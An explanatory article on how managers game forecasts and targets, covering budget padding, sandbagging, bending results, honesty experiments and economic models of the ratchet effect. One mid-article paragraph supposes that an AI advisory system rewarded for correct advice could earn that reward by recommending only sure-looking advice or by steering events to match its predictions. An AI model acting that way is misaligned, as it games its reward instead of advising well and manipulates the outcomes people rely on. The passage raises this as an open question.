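# Gaming when workers both forecast and deliver their own results

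## Two ways to make a forecast come true

Many organisations ask the same person to predict a result and then produce it. A regional sales manager tells head office in September how much the region will sell by Christmas, then spends the autumn selling it. Factory directors do the same with output, and heads of company divisions with profit. This makes sense because whoever is closest to the work usually knows most about it, but it also gives that person two ways to look accurate without foresight. They can forecast a number that will be easy to hit, or they can adjust the result to fit the forecast. Economists and accountants call both gaming, meaning behaviour that improves a score without improving what the score is meant to measure.

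Suppose a sales manager has spent months talking to customers and knows that the region can sell 120 units next quarter. Planners at head office have little besides last year's figures, and they guess 100. Economists call head office the principal, the party who sets the reward, and the manager the agent, the party who does the work and knows more about it. What the manager knows about the customers and head office does not is private information. The forecast is the sales figure the manager tells head office to expect. The target is the level of sales against which head office judges or pays the manager. People often use the two words interchangeably, and many companies use one number for both, because head office asks for a forecast and then writes it into the bonus plan as the target.

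Chen (2005), in *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning*, puts the manager's advantage into one line of algebra. Sales X are the sum of the agent's selling effort a, the market condition θ and random noise ε:

X = a + θ + ε

The agent learns θ before agreeing to a contract and chooses a afterwards, but the firm observes only X. Suppose there is no noise, and the manager's 120 units consist of 100 that anyone would get from the market and 20 that come from hard work. A quarterly result of 100 units could then mean a good market and an idle manager (100 + 0) or a poor market and a diligent one (80 + 20), and head office would want to treat the two very differently.

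### Why head office needs the number

Head office could avoid the problem by never asking for a forecast, but it needs one because other people have to make commitments before the sales come in. In Chen's model, the firm sets its production quantity before it knows demand, then sells any surplus at a low price and covers any shortage with an emergency run at a higher cost. Suppose a unit normally costs $50 to make, costs $80 in a rush, and sells for $20 as surplus. If the plant makes 100 units and customers want 120, the firm spends an extra $600 making the other 20 in a rush. It also loses $600 if the plant makes 120 and customers want only 100, because it sells the surplus 20 for $30 less than each cost to make.

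In a large company, several people handle a forecast before production begins. *Designing Incentive Systems for Truthful Forecast Information Sharing Within a Firm* (Scheele, 2017) describes this process at a European drug maker, given the pseudonym PharmaCo. Product managers in each country forecast sales three months ahead. Demand managers turned the forecasts into stock requirements, which supply managers added up across countries to plan production. Demand managers could challenge a forecast in a monthly meeting, but the product manager made the final decision. When forecasts were far too high, demand managers had to cancel orders, which disrupted the plants or left them with excess stock.

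Small firms also rely on forecasts. For *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) surveyed more than 6,000 American businesses, half of which had at most two employees. In one wave, 76.4% of firms ranked forecasting among the three most important factors in at least one decision about working hours, staff numbers, materials, advertising or capital spending.

The need is greatest where one producer's output is another's input. Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), made this point about planned economies, where a shortage of some component can stop the factories downstream and an unplanned surplus has almost no value. Planners there have to know roughly who will produce what. Weitzman accepts that dropping targets and simply paying for output might work where nobody needs to coordinate. Elsewhere, planners would still need someone to tell them in advance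 how much will be produced.

### The number and the result

When head office asks for a forecast, the manager controls both the forecast and the result. The manager can pad the forecast by stating less than they expect, such as 100 when they expect 120. Accountants call this cushion budget slack when it is included in a budget. The manager can also bend the result by changing when sales happen, what the region sells, how good it is, or how the books record it. For example, the manager might ask a friendly customer to take January's order in December, or hold a signed order until the new quarter begins.

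Suppose head office sees a forecast of 100 units and sales of 100. Customers may have wanted 100, as the manager predicted. They may have wanted 120, and the manager forecast 100 and then took the last few weeks off. Or they may have wanted 90, and the manager brought forward ten orders from the following quarter. Head office sees the same two figures in all three cases, so the manager looks like a perfect forecaster in each.

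A longer record makes gaming somewhat easier to detect. If a manager borrows ten orders from the next quarter, that quarter will be ten short unless the manager borrows again. An agent who biases the forecast but doesn't manipulate the result will err on the same side too often. Scheele used this check at PharmaCo. An unbiased forecaster should come in too high about half the time, but 58% of forecasts across the company's sales units were too high. The check only works when results differ from forecasts, so it finds no bias in a manager who forecasts 100 orders and stops at 100.

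Investors face a similar puzzle when a company announces its profits, and finance executives believe that investors respond with suspicion. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed and interviewed more than 400 such executives. One explanation they draw from the answers is that investors assume most firms can "find the money" to reach an earnings target, and so conclude that a company that misses by a cent or two per share must be hiding something worse. If the company had itself guided analysts to the figure, the miss also suggests that its managers cannot predict the company's future. Executives' beliefs about what investors think are weaker evidence than investors' own behaviour. But if the executives are right, the possibility of bending results hurts honest firms, because hitting a target proves little when any firm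 could have arranged it, and an honest miss looks like a sign of serious trouble.

### Three ways to pay the manager

How much this matters depends on how head office pays the manager. It might pay for the result itself, at $10 per unit sold. It might treat the forecast as a target and pay $500 for reaching it, plus $10 for every unit above. Or it might pay a matching reward of $500, minus $10 for every unit by which sales exceed or fall short of the manager's own forecast.

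| What the manager does | Pay for the result | Pay for meeting the target | Matching reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts 120, sells 120 | $1,200 | $500 | $500 |
| Forecasts 100, sells 120 | $1,200 | $700 | $300 |
| Forecasts 100, sells 100 | $1,000 | $500 | $500 |

In *Paying People to Lie* (2003), Jensen recommends pay that rises in a straight line with results, because a manager whose bonus does not depend on a target has no financial reason to hide what the region can sell. A manager whose region can sell 120 gains nothing by forecasting 100, but gains nothing by forecasting 120 either, and so has no reason to take much trouble over a number that the plant badly needs.

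Jensen's argument also assumes that the forecast can't affect the manager's income in any other way, but it can when the plant makes what the manager forecasts. The manager loses $10 for every sale missed because stock ran out and nothing for surplus stock, so the safe course is to forecast 140. Something close to this happened at PharmaCo, where product managers' bonuses depended on revenue and market share but not on forecast quality. For four example products that Scheele tracked over 48 months, forecasts averaged 16.2% above demand. Jensen also concedes that a dishonest manager on straight-line pay may still overstate the sales figures, and offers no remedy except good controls and stiff penalties.

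Targets have a better rationale than their reputation suggests. Even hard work may sell little in a bad year, so, as Chen notes, it makes sense to judge salespeople against their territory's potential rather than on raw volume. But only the salesperson knows that potential, and a firm that asks for it can expect the lowest figure the salesperson dares to give. In the example, the manager loses $200 by being honest, and also gives up a margin for error. With a target of 120, one cancelled order loses the whole $500, while with a target of 100 the manager can lose 20 sales and still collect.

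Target pay encourages bending as well as padding. A manager who has sold 97 units by the last week of the quarter can earn $500 by selling three more, and the easiest way is to get next quarter's customers to buy early. If head office bases the next target on this quarter's sales, the manager may instead hold sales back to keep that target low (the ratchet effect).

The damage from a padded forecast can far exceed the bonus at stake. Jensen describes a large beverage company whose regional vice-president of sales forecast far too little demand for a quarter, to make the target easy to beat, and insisted that the estimate was accurate. The operations staff believed it, and the whole region ran out of the company's core product for the holiday season. Jensen does not name the company or give the cost, so the case only illustrates the problem. The mechanism is the same as in the example, where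 the manager gains $200 and the plant makes 20 units too few.

A matching reward penalizes selling more than forecast, but a manager can still earn it by holding sales down to a low forecast. Forecasting 100 and selling 120 now loses the manager $200 instead of gaining $200. Someone with no influence over sales could do no better than to state an honest best guess. A manager who can influence sales, however, can forecast 100 and stop at 100, which earns the same $500 as forecasting 120 and selling 120, for less work. A manager who forecasts zero and sells nothing also earns $500.

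Even after an honest forecast, a manager has a reason to manipulate the results. If the manager has forecast 120 orders and has 113, pulling seven forward is worth $70. If the manager has 128, delaying eight is worth $80. A reward for matching the forecast can therefore give a manager a reason to hold back orders, which pay for results never does.

### Matching rewards in use

PharmaCo tried a mild version of a matching reward in one European country in 2010. It scored accuracy as one minus the gap between forecast and actual sales, divided by actual sales, with a floor of zero. (A forecast of 100 against sales of 120 scores 83%.) The company then tied 6% of a product manager's variable pay to an accuracy target. Variable pay was 12% of salary, so under 1% of salary was at stake. Scheele compared the year before the announcement with the year after the change:

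| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, consumer products | 55.2% | 62.6% |
| Accuracy, prescription medicines | 71.0% | 72.2% |
| Forecasts above actual sales, consumer products | 68.6% | 55.4% |
| Forecasts above actual sales, prescription medicines | 58.0% | 52.6% |

This is a single case, and Scheele warns that other causes may have contributed. The accuracy figures alone also cannot show whether forecasts moved towards sales or sales moved towards forecasts, because both raise accuracy equally under the formula. Better forecasting is the more likely explanation here, because over six times as much of the product managers' bonus depended on revenue and market share as on accuracy, so they had little reason to trim sales.

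Bloom and colleagues offered a purer matching reward. Business owners forecast their next three months' revenue through a large payments company, and received a gift card if the actual figure was within 10% of the forecast. The card was usually worth $25, but in some waves the researchers varied it at random from nothing to $400. Only 18% of 18,060 forecasts landed in the range, and each additional $100 raised that share by just 0.9 percentage points. The owners had some control over their revenue, but few seem to have used it to win. This is not very surprising, because the median firm took in $72,000 a year, or about $18,000 a quarter, and an owner who was $3,000 above the range would have had to turn away or divert that much in sales to get the card. A matching reward encourages gaming only if it is worth more to workers than what they lose by changing their results.

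A chief executive has more at stake, even though no contract spells out the formula. Lee, Matsunaga and Park (2012), in *Management Forecast Outcomes, CEO Credibility, and CEO Turnover*, found that when a firm performs poorly, its chief executive is more likely to leave if management's forecasts had larger errors. This holds whether the forecasts were too high or too low, much as in the $10-per-unit formula.

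It is less clear whether such pressure leads companies to bend their results. Call, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Short-term earnings guidance and accrual-based earnings management*, cite earlier work by Kasznik, who found that firms falling short of their own annual profit forecasts made accounting choices that raised reported income. But their own study found that firms issuing quarterly forecasts adjusted their accounts less than similar firms that issued none. One explanation they suggest is that managers who can talk the market's expectations towards their own have less need to adjust the accounts. If so, the two kinds of gaming are partly substitutes, and preventing one may push people towards the other.

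An AI system that advises people may be in the sales manager's position if its developers reward it when its advice turns out to be right. It could earn that reward by judging well, by recommending only what is sure to look right, or by influencing events to match its advice. It is unclear how far the evidence from sales forces, factories and company divisions applies to such a system.

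## Padding budgets and understating forecasts

Budgets can contain slack in costs as well as in sales targets. A manager who expects a job to cost $60,000 and gets a budget of $80,000 has $20,000 of slack. *Shared interest and honesty in budget reporting* (Church, Hannan and Kuang, 2012) includes both kinds in its definition, but only if the manager deliberately understates revenue or capacity, or deliberately overstates costs.

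Sandbagging means deliberately forecasting less than one expects to deliver, in order to get slack. For example, a sales manager who expects to sell 120 units might forecast 100, but the attempt fails if head office sets the target at 120 anyway. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Games Managers Play at Budget Time* describes managers who routinely sandbag and then look like heroes when they beat the plan. Its example is the president of a $700 million brokerage business, who was reluctant to commit to the earnings growth the chief executive proposed. But reluctance alone doesn't show sandbagging, because a president might sincerely think a target is too high.

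### When a low forecast is honest

Suppose the sales manager is unsure what sales will be, and they follow a bell curve centred on 120 units, with about two-thirds of outcomes between 100 and 140. The manager forecasts 110, which is close to the 30th percentile, so sales will fall short of it about three times in ten.

Whether this is padding depends on what head office asked for. If it asked for a best guess, and the manager expected 120 but said 110 to get an easier target, the forecast contains 10 units of slack. If it asked for a figure that the region would reach 70% of the time, 110 is the honest answer. The manager can also say that they expect 120 but would like the company to plan on 110. Head office can then knowingly accept or refuse the 10 units as a reserve against uncertainty.

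The manager may even be protecting the company. Suppose the product spoils, and each unsold unit loses the company the $50 it cost to make plus $20 to destroy it, while each unit the plant has to make in a rush costs an extra $30. At 110 units, making one more has a 70% chance of saving $30 and a 30% chance of losing $70. The expected saving and the expected loss are both $21, so 110 is the best number to make. But if the manager gives 110 without explanation, and the plant mistakes it for expected sales and subtracts its own allowance for spoilage, the plant will make too few.

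Finally, a manager who sincerely believes that 110 is the midpoint has made an error, which isn't slack under the definition but harms the plant just as much. A manager who always forecasts the 30th percentile will beat the forecast in about eight quarters out of twelve. One who forecasts the midpoint will do at least that well about one time in five, by luck. Three years of results are therefore weak evidence of whether a manager is biased, and even a much longer record cannot separate deliberate padding from sincere pessimism.

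### Why some forecasts are too low and others too high

Managers have a reason to err in whichever direction pays them, and that depends on how the company uses the number.

| Use of the number | Revenue or output | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a bonus target | Understated | Overstated |
| Handing out money for existing work | | Overstated |
| Deciding how much stock to make | Overstated | |
| Deciding whether to approve a project | Overstated | Understated |

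The same manager can therefore be too pessimistic about next year's sales and too optimistic about a proposed new factory. Similarly, PharmaCo's product managers forecast too high because their forecasts secured stock for them to sell.

Capital budgeting, in which a company chooses among long-term investments, often gives managers a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a project costs $10 million and its manager expects it to return $11 million a year later, a gain of 10%. If the company only funds projects with a forecast gain of at least 15%, the manager has to forecast $11.5 million to get the project approved. Brunner and Ostermaier note that more than half of American and Canadian firms use such minimums, called hurdle rates, and usually set them above their cost of capital. If this company pays 8% for its capital, an honest forecast would get a profitable project rejected, so some managers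 probably tell themselves that exaggerating corrects a bad rule.

MIT Sloan Management Review reports that talented and charismatic managers commonly win funding for projects that would be rejected on the numbers alone. This is the impression of consultants who have watched hundreds of funding pitches, and they don't give a count.

Large public projects provide better data, because governments publish both the estimate and the final bill. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) compared the two for 258 transport projects. Costs exceeded the estimate in almost nine projects out of ten, and by 28% on average. The researchers argued that honest mistakes would include overestimates as well as underestimates and would shrink as planners learned, but they found that estimates had not improved over 70 years. They concluded that planners and promoters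 were misrepresenting costs to get projects approved.

That conclusion is plausible, but the figures don't establish it. Planners may be sincerely optimistic. Selection would also produce some overruns even if no estimate were biased. If ten cities send in honest but imprecise estimates for similar railways, and a ministry funds the three cheapest, it will tend to pick cities whose estimates were too low by accident. To show intent, someone would have to know what the planners believed when they wrote the estimates.

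After approval, an exaggerated forecast can also become a target. A manager who will have to deliver the $11.5 million and expects to be in the same job when the results come in has some reason to promise less. That reason is much weaker for managers who expect to move on first.

### A budget round at one company

Jensen follows one unnamed company through a budget round that lasted from May to November. In mid-May, the finance and strategy chiefs set a target for company-wide net income, working backwards from what Wall Street analysts expected. In early June, the head of each business unit submitted a forecast that was low enough to be safe without infuriating the chief executive. The forecasts added up to far less than the target, and the unit heads spent the next month explaining why they could not earn more.

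In July, the chief executive and the unit heads bargained over who would close the gap, and the better negotiator took on much less of it. Suppose two units each expect to earn $60 million but forecast $50 million, and the company wants $120 million in total. If the better negotiator accepts $5 million of the $20 million gap and the other accepts $15 million, their targets are $55 million and $65 million. The targets add up to what the company wants, but the first unit can meet its target with little effort and the second will probably miss.

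The same bargaining then began inside each unit. In many of them, up to 60% of expenses came from other departments, so managers had more to gain by pushing costs onto colleagues than by raising revenue. By September, they could hardly agree to pay for anything shared. The company ended up with 14 incompatible email systems, and connecting them later took up a substantial part of a $100 million project.

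The units presented their plans to senior management the same month and concentrated on reasons they might fail, because a convincing case could lower the target. One unit knew it had to redesign a product for security reasons. For five years it cited the cost of this work to argue for a lower target. Management refused, and the unit never started the redesign. In 1998 the unit lost $30 million to fraud, about half of which the redesign could have prevented.

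Over five years, net income was the only budgeted figure the company hit, while revenues and expenses were each off by at least 10%. Revenue usually came in low, and managers then cut spending, mostly on research and investment, until net income matched the plan. They collected their bonuses, which depended only on net income.

Jensen adds that superiors learn to expect padding and respond by overstating what their subordinates can do. Suppose head office adds 20% to every sales forecast, and three managers each expect to sell 120. One forecasts 100 and gets a target of 120, so the two distortions cancel. An honest manager who forecasts 120 gets a target of 144, while a bolder one who forecasts 84 gets about 101. Honest managers soon learn to pad, and head office learns to add more. By then, the forecasts depend mainly on how much each manager dares to hide, and plant managers still don't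 know how much to make.

Jensen says that many companies work this way but doesn't count them. Some evidence suggests that involving managers can reduce padding. *The Intervening Effect of Information Asymmetry on Budget Participation and Segment Slack* (2007) found that letting managers take part in budgeting had two offsetting effects. One reduced padding, because managers revealed private information and had less left to exploit.

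### How much people pad in experiments

Head office can't measure slack directly, but researchers can, either by supplying participants' private information themselves or by setting a task so predictable that they can easily work out the expected output.

Stevens (2002), in *The Effects of Reputation and Ethics on Budgetary Slack*, paid 52 students to decode numbers into letters in three-minute rounds. Before each round, students set their own budgets. Stevens asked them to budget what they expected to produce, but let them choose any number. They earned $1.35 a round plus five cents for every unit above the budget. A typical student produced about 15 units a round, so an honest budget of 15 paid $1.35, while a budget of zero paid $2.10 for the same work.

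By the fifth round, slack averaged 41% of expected output. Some students budgeted zero and others left themselves no slack at all. Stevens also varied what the experimenter, who played the manager, could see:

| What the manager saw | Average slack |
|---|---|
| Budget and past output | 36% |
| Budget only | 26% |
| Neither | 60% |

With groups this small, only the difference between 26% and 60% was statistically significant. Students with more privacy cared less about what the manager thought of them, but were about as likely as the others to call padding unethical. In the most private group, more students budgeted zero as the rounds went on, so slack might have risen further in a longer experiment.

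Earlier experiments had found less padding. Stevens cites one from 1988 in which people set budgets about 20% below what they expected to produce, but the experimenter counted their output by hand. Young reported in 1985 that people felt more pressure to be truthful when the superior knew what they could produce, and that those who felt more pressure padded less. So some of the honesty in the early experiments was probably a response to being watched.

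Moral disapproval did not stop the padding. *Determinants of Moral Judgments Regarding Budgetary Slack* (Hobson, Mellon and Stevens, 2011) compared these students with another group from the same experiment, whose pay formula rewarded honest budgets and whose slack averaged only 3.6%. The students whose pay rewarded padding created far more slack, but they were also more likely to judge large amounts of it unethical.

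Evans, Hannan, Krishnan and colleagues (2001), in *Honesty in managerial reporting*, studied cost reports instead of output. Their design became the standard one. In a later version by Krishnan, Marinich and Shields (2013), in *Participative Budgeting, Psychological Contracts, and Honesty of Communication*, a participant learns that a job will cost some amount between $2 and $8, asks a superior for a budget, and keeps whatever is left over. The superior never finds out the true cost. Both teams measured honesty as the share of the available money that people gave up:

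honesty = 1 − (money claimed ÷ money available)

If the job costs $5, a participant can pad the budget by at most $3, by asking for $8. A request for $8 scores 0%, $6 scores 67%, and $5 scores 100%.

Economic models that assume people care only about money predict an honesty score of zero. Evans and colleagues found that people gave up money to report honestly or partly honestly. Hobson and colleagues note that people in that study also did not lie more when lying paid more. This second finding may not hold generally. *Honesty Is the Best Policy–When There Is Money in It* reports an experiment in which stronger incentive pay made people less truthful. Honest peers made them more truthful, but this effect was weaker when the incentives were strong.

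### What makes people more or less honest

Krishnan and colleagues studied how people respond when a superior asks for their views and then disregards them. They use the term psychological contract for what an employee believes the employer has promised, whether or not anyone wrote it down. An employee who is told that budgeting is participative expects their request to count. The researchers assigned 82 MBA students to three kinds of superior, and a computer secretly played them all. They calculated the firm's profit as if each completed job sold for $8.

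| What the superior did | Honesty | Firm's profit per round |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every request in full | 77% | $2.21 |
| Always allowed $5, whatever the request | 65% | $1.49 |
| Cut every request by about $1 | 54% | $1.05 |

The superior who cut every request behaved much like the executives in Jensen's account, and got the least honest reports. Resentment is one possible explanation, since participants had less trust in superiors who overrode them and thought those superiors less honest. Self-defence may be another, because someone who expects a $1 cut has to ask for $1 extra to cover the cost of the job.

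Participants who moved from a less generous superior to one who approved everything remained less honest than those who had a generous superior from the start, with honesty averaging 63% compared with 76%. A company that stops second-guessing its managers may therefore have to wait some time for better forecasts.

Guidance from superiors doesn't always have this effect. In *The Behavioral Effect of Cost Targets on Managerial Cost Reporting Honesty*, Newman gave participants cost targets that didn't affect their pay. Participants reported costs more honestly with a moderate target than with a low target, a high target or no target.

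Church and colleagues found much less honesty with the same measure. Their 174 undergraduates worked in pairs, each with a manager who reported costs and an assistant who had no say. Managers who kept all the slack scored 19%. When they had to split it equally with the assistant, they scored 10%, although the researchers had adjusted the payments so that padding earned managers the same amount either way. Sharing seems to have given managers an excuse, as 43 of the 44 who shared thought their assistant wanted a padded budget. In a second experiment, managers who knew that the assistant preferred a truthful report padded less. When a whole team's bonus depends on the target, a manager can similarly regard padding as a favour to colleagues.

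It's hard to say why the MBA students scored 77% and the undergraduates 19%. The groups differed in age and work experience, the undergraduates could make more from a single lie, and the MBA students could give their slack to charity. At the least, the gap means that no single figure for human honesty applies to every workplace.

### Honesty, fairness and appearances

Someone who asks for $5 instead of $8 may dislike lying or think that taking all the money is unfair. Rankin, Schwartz and Young (2008), in *The effect of honesty and superior authority on budget proposals*, separated these motives by changing only the wording. Some participants had to state what the project cost, while others proposed how to divide the profit. The money at stake was the same, but only those stating a cost could lie. They padded less than the others, but only when participants had the final say. When the superior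 could reject the budget, the difference disappeared, apparently because participants saw the exchange as a negotiation.

This is a serious problem for relying on honesty to restrain managers, because real superiors can nearly always say no. Douthit and Stevens (2015), in *The Robustness of Honesty Effects on Budget Proposals*, suspected that the earlier design had drawn subordinates' attention to fairness by showing them what the superior would earn. When they hid the superior's earnings, having to state a cost reduced padding substantially, even though the superior could refuse. This version is probably more realistic, since subordinates in companies rarely know exactly what a budget is worth to their boss. In a second experiment, superiors could offer higher salaries, and subordinates responded by padding less, but the savings did not cover the extra pay.

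*How Far Will Managers go to Look Like a Good Steward?* (Abdel-Rahim, Hales and Stevens, 2019) gives a less flattering explanation. In its game, an investor gives money to a manager, the money grows, and a random production cost takes some of it. The manager then takes some as pay and returns the rest. Managers returned more when a report revealed their true pay than when it showed only the amount they returned. When managers could write the report themselves and label some of their pay as production costs, they took as much as they did when the report showed only the amount returned, and they disguised part of what they took.

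In a second experiment, managers could easily avoid lying by choosing the vague report, which contained no false statement. About 70% chose the detailed report anyway, and most managers falsified it. They did this even though the game was anonymous and they had no reputation to protect. On average, managers in the first experiment did not consider the relabelling dishonest, although investors did.

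*Honest Lies* describes a similar pattern in an experiment where people predicted die rolls and later reported the results themselves, with pay for accurate predictions. They could have earned more by choosing predictions that would be easier to match. About 95% gave up money to appear honest, but only 44% showed a preference for honesty itself. Once they had established an honest appearance, people cheated as much as they could. This suggests that managers may sometimes keep their padding moderate to hide it. A manager who asks for $6 for a $5 job looks more trustworthy than one who always asks for $8, and can pad the budget again next year.

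### The case for leaving some slack

Some researchers think that companies are better off with a little slack. Stevens cites Cyert and March, who argued that slack helps an organisation absorb shocks. Stevens also cites field research by Merchant, which suggested that superiors may knowingly allow slack to encourage coordination, motivation and innovation. Douthit and Stevens distinguish this spare capacity, called organisational slack, from budget slack, which managers obtain by misstating what they expect.

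A buffer against bad luck is useful, but hiding one in every budget is wasteful. Suppose ten regions each face the bell curve described earlier, and each forecasts the 30th percentile, just over 10 units below what it expects. Together they hide about 105 units. If the regions' luck is independent, good and bad results partly cancel, and a single reserve of about 33 units would let head office be 70% sure of reaching the total. The saving shrinks if the regions tend to have bad years together, and vanishes if they always do. Even then, planners who can see the reserve can move it to where it is needed.

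Managers can reasonably reply that head office takes any reserve it can see. In Jensen's company, a unit that admitted in June to having a spare $5 million would surely have lost it in July. Hidden slack might therefore protect experiments that a visible budget line would not. But it only does so if managers spend it on experiments, and the managers in that company cut research and investment to protect their bonuses. One company can't settle whether slack helps innovation, but this example shows that slack doesn't guarantee it.

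A better argument is that a firm may have to allow some slack to get information from its managers. In the earlier example, a job costs between $2 and $8 and sells for $8. If managers care only about money and the firm grants every request, they always ask for $8 and the firm earns nothing. It does better to offer a fixed $5 to any manager who says the job can be done for that. Half the jobs go ahead and the firm earns $3 on each, so its average profit across all jobs is $1.50. Managers keep an average of 75 cents in slack. A lower offer would reduce the slack but also lose good projects. At $4, managers' average slack would fall to 33 cents, but only a third of the jobs would go ahead, and the firm's average profit would fall to $1.33.

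Whether the firm should set such a limit depends on how honest its managers are. The average job costs $5, so $3 is available to claim, and a firm that grants every request keeps roughly the share of that $3 that its managers don't claim. Granting every request is better for the firm than the $5 limit if managers score above about 50% on the honesty measure. The MBA students with the generous superior scored well above that, and the undergraduates scored far below it.

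## Holding back results to keep later targets low

Padding a forecast makes this year's target easier. A manager can also make next year's target easier by selling less than the region could, because many companies base each new target on the latest result.

Target ratcheting means that the principal raises the next target after a good result. The ratchet effect occurs when the agent responds by holding back results. The name comes from a wheel that turns only one way, and some companies' targets likewise rise after good years but don't fall after bad ones. Other companies also lower targets after bad years, and economists call both practices target ratcheting.

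Target ratcheting can happen without any ratchet effect, so a rising target doesn't show that anyone held back. Suppose head office raises the target from 100 units to 108 after a manager sells 120. A manager who retires in December has no reason to care about next year's target and will sell as much as before. A manager who wants a promotion more than a bonus, or who has never worked out how head office sets the target, may do the same. If the market has grown, 108 may also be easier to reach than 100 was.

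### What one more sale is worth

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, worked out how an enterprise should weigh a bigger reward today against harder targets later. His model includes uncertainty, but a version without it gives the main result. Head office pays a bonus of b for each unit above the target and takes back b for each unit below. It then adds a share λ of any overshoot to the next target:

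next target = current target + λ × (sales − current target)

The manager knows this rule, expects to stay in the job indefinitely, and discounts future pay at an interest rate of r a year. Suppose the manager sells one more unit this year and leaves all later sales unchanged. The manager earns b more immediately, but next year's target is λ higher, which costs the manager λb. Next year's sales then exceed the target by λ less than they would have, so head office adds λ² less to the following target, leaving it λ − λ², or λ(1 − λ), higher. The increase is multiplied by 1 − λ again every year after that.

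With a bonus of $10, λ = 0.4 and r = 0.1, one more sale has these effects:

| Year | Increase in target | Change in bonus | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 0 | +$10.00 | +$10.00 |
| Next year | 0.400 | −$4.00 | −$3.64 |
| Year after | 0.240 | −$2.40 | −$1.98 |
| Third year | 0.144 | −$1.44 | −$1.08 |
| All later years | 0.216 in total | −$2.16 | −$1.30 |

The later losses are worth $8 today, so the sale is worth only $2 to the manager. The general formula comes from adding up the losses:

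loss = b × [λ/(1 + r) + λ(1 − λ)/(1 + r)² + λ(1 − λ)²/(1 + r)³ + …]

Each term is (1 − λ)/(1 + r) times the one before, so the sum is the first term divided by one minus that ratio, which simplifies to bλ/(r + λ). Subtracting this from b leaves

value of one more unit = b × r/(r + λ)

With these numbers, the manager keeps 0.1/0.5, or one fifth of the bonus, and four fifths of the incentive is gone.

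The increases in the target add up to one unit, whatever λ is, so the bonus works like an interest-free loan. The manager gets $10 now, pays it back in instalments, and gains only the interest. A higher λ means faster repayment. With annual reviews, a manager who discounts at 10% a year keeps half the bonus at λ = 0.1 and about 9% at λ = 1. If head office resets the target monthly, less interest builds up between reviews, and the same manager keeps only about 2% at λ = 0.4.

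The output lost to ratcheting depends on how hard the extra units are to sell. Suppose the region sells 100 units without effort, the next unit takes effort that the manager values at 50 cents, the one after that $1, and so on. Without ratcheting, the manager sells 120 units, stopping at the one that takes $10 of effort. With ratcheting, an extra unit is worth only $2 to the manager, who stops at 104. If the target starts at 100, it reaches 103.7 within five years. From then on, the manager hits it almost exactly every year, and head office has no sign that the region could sell 120.

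A manager who will leave soon loses less to higher later targets. One who plans to leave after next year loses only the first year's share and keeps $6.36 of the $10. A manager already in their final year keeps all of it.

### Why head office uses what it learns

If ratcheting destroys so much incentive, head office might seem better off fixing the target for good. But last year's sales tell it something about the region that it didn't know. Hwang (2018), in *Target Ambiguity and Ratchet Effect*, shows how a careful planner would use this information. The planner starts with an estimate of what the region can sell given normal effort. Call the variance of the planner's uncertainty τ², and the variance that luck adds to sales σ². If the planner assumes that the manager worked as hard as expected, the estimate should move by this share of any surprise:

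λ = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

If the planner's estimate is typically out by 20 units and luck typically moves sales by 10, λ is 400/500, or 0.8. If the two figures are swapped, λ is 0.2. Hwang concludes that the ratchet effect is stronger when head office knows less about what is achievable. Head office also has the most need then for workers not to hold back results.

Weitzman's manager knows the rule in advance, and head office sticks to it. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) thought real planners rarely commit to a rule in this way. In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, they studied a planner who chooses a new pay scheme each year, using what was learned the year before.

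In their model, a firm has either high or low productivity, and only the firm knows which. The planner pays it a lump sum plus a bonus per unit of output for two years, and sets the pay so that a low-productivity firm just breaks even. A high-productivity firm can produce the same output for less, so it makes a profit as long as the planner can't tell which kind it is. Once its output reveals its high productivity, the planner cuts its pay until it also just breaks even.

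An able firm must therefore decide whether to imitate a less able one in the first year. Suppose imitation costs it $200 in profit, because it produces less than would be most profitable that year. In return, it keeps some profit in the second year, depending on what the planner believes. If the planner is certain that productivity is low, the able firm makes $400. If the planner has learned nothing, it makes only $150, because a planner who thinks the firm may well be able offers a smaller bonus.

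| Cost of hiding | What able firms do |
|---|---|
| Under $150 | All hide |
| $150 to $400 | Some hide |
| Over $400 | None hide |

At $200, only some able firms hide. If they all hid, the planner could learn nothing from low output, and hiding would bring in just $150, so some would stop. If none hid, the planner would take low output as proof that a firm couldn't produce more, and hiding would bring in $400, so some would start.

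The planner can learn more about how able firms are by offering a bigger first-year bonus, because firms then normally lose more money by holding back. Freixas and colleagues also found cases where the planner does best by setting first-year pay so low that less able firms produce nothing. An able firm can then hide only by producing nothing too, which is less tempting than cutting its output slightly.

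Commitment here means a credible promise not to use today's results against the agent later. A planner who could commit would never do worse, since it could always promise the schemes it would have chosen anyway. Freixas and colleagues suggest several reasons why planners don't commit: the planner can change the scheme at will, a successor may ignore the promise, and a plan covering every future possibility is expensive to write. The problem also occurs outside planned economies, and they mention the efficient typist who quickly ends up with too much work.

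### Why a bigger bonus may not be enough

When firms have only two possible levels of efficiency, a large enough bonus can get the more efficient ones to reveal themselves. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, studied firms whose efficiency can take any value in a range. In their model, a regulator pays a firm to carry out a project in each of two years and sees what the project costs, but not how efficient the firm is or how hard it tried. They proved that no first-year pay scheme can get every firm to reveal exactly how efficient it is.

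Complete honesty is never the firm's best choice, because it can gain by pretending to be very slightly less efficient than it is. The pretence moves the firm away from its best choice for the first year, but small departures from a best choice cost very little. In the second year, the firm gains in proportion to the pretence. For example, hiding d units of ability might cost 10 cents times d² and bring in $1 times d. Hiding one unit would then cost 10 cents and gain $1, while hiding ten would cost $10 and gain $10.

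The regulator could try to stop firms from understating their ability by offering much steeper rewards for good first-year results. But rewards steep enough to do that would tempt less efficient firms to push themselves to look efficient for one year, collect the reward and quit before the regulator held them to the higher standard.

If the regulator could commit to offering the same scheme in both years, whatever it learned in the first, the ratchet effect would disappear. But efficient firms would then keep a profit that the regulator would rather not pay. The regulator therefore gains by breaking its promise once a firm has revealed its ability, so a sensible firm needs some reason to believe the promise.

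Laffont and Tirole note that their result also depends on the firm having nothing to gain elsewhere by looking good. They contrast it with a model by Holmström in which employers compete for a manager, who therefore tries to seem more able than they are. A salesperson who hopes to be hired by a rival has to weigh the benefit of showing strong results against the higher target those results would bring next year.

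### The case that ratcheting need not reduce output

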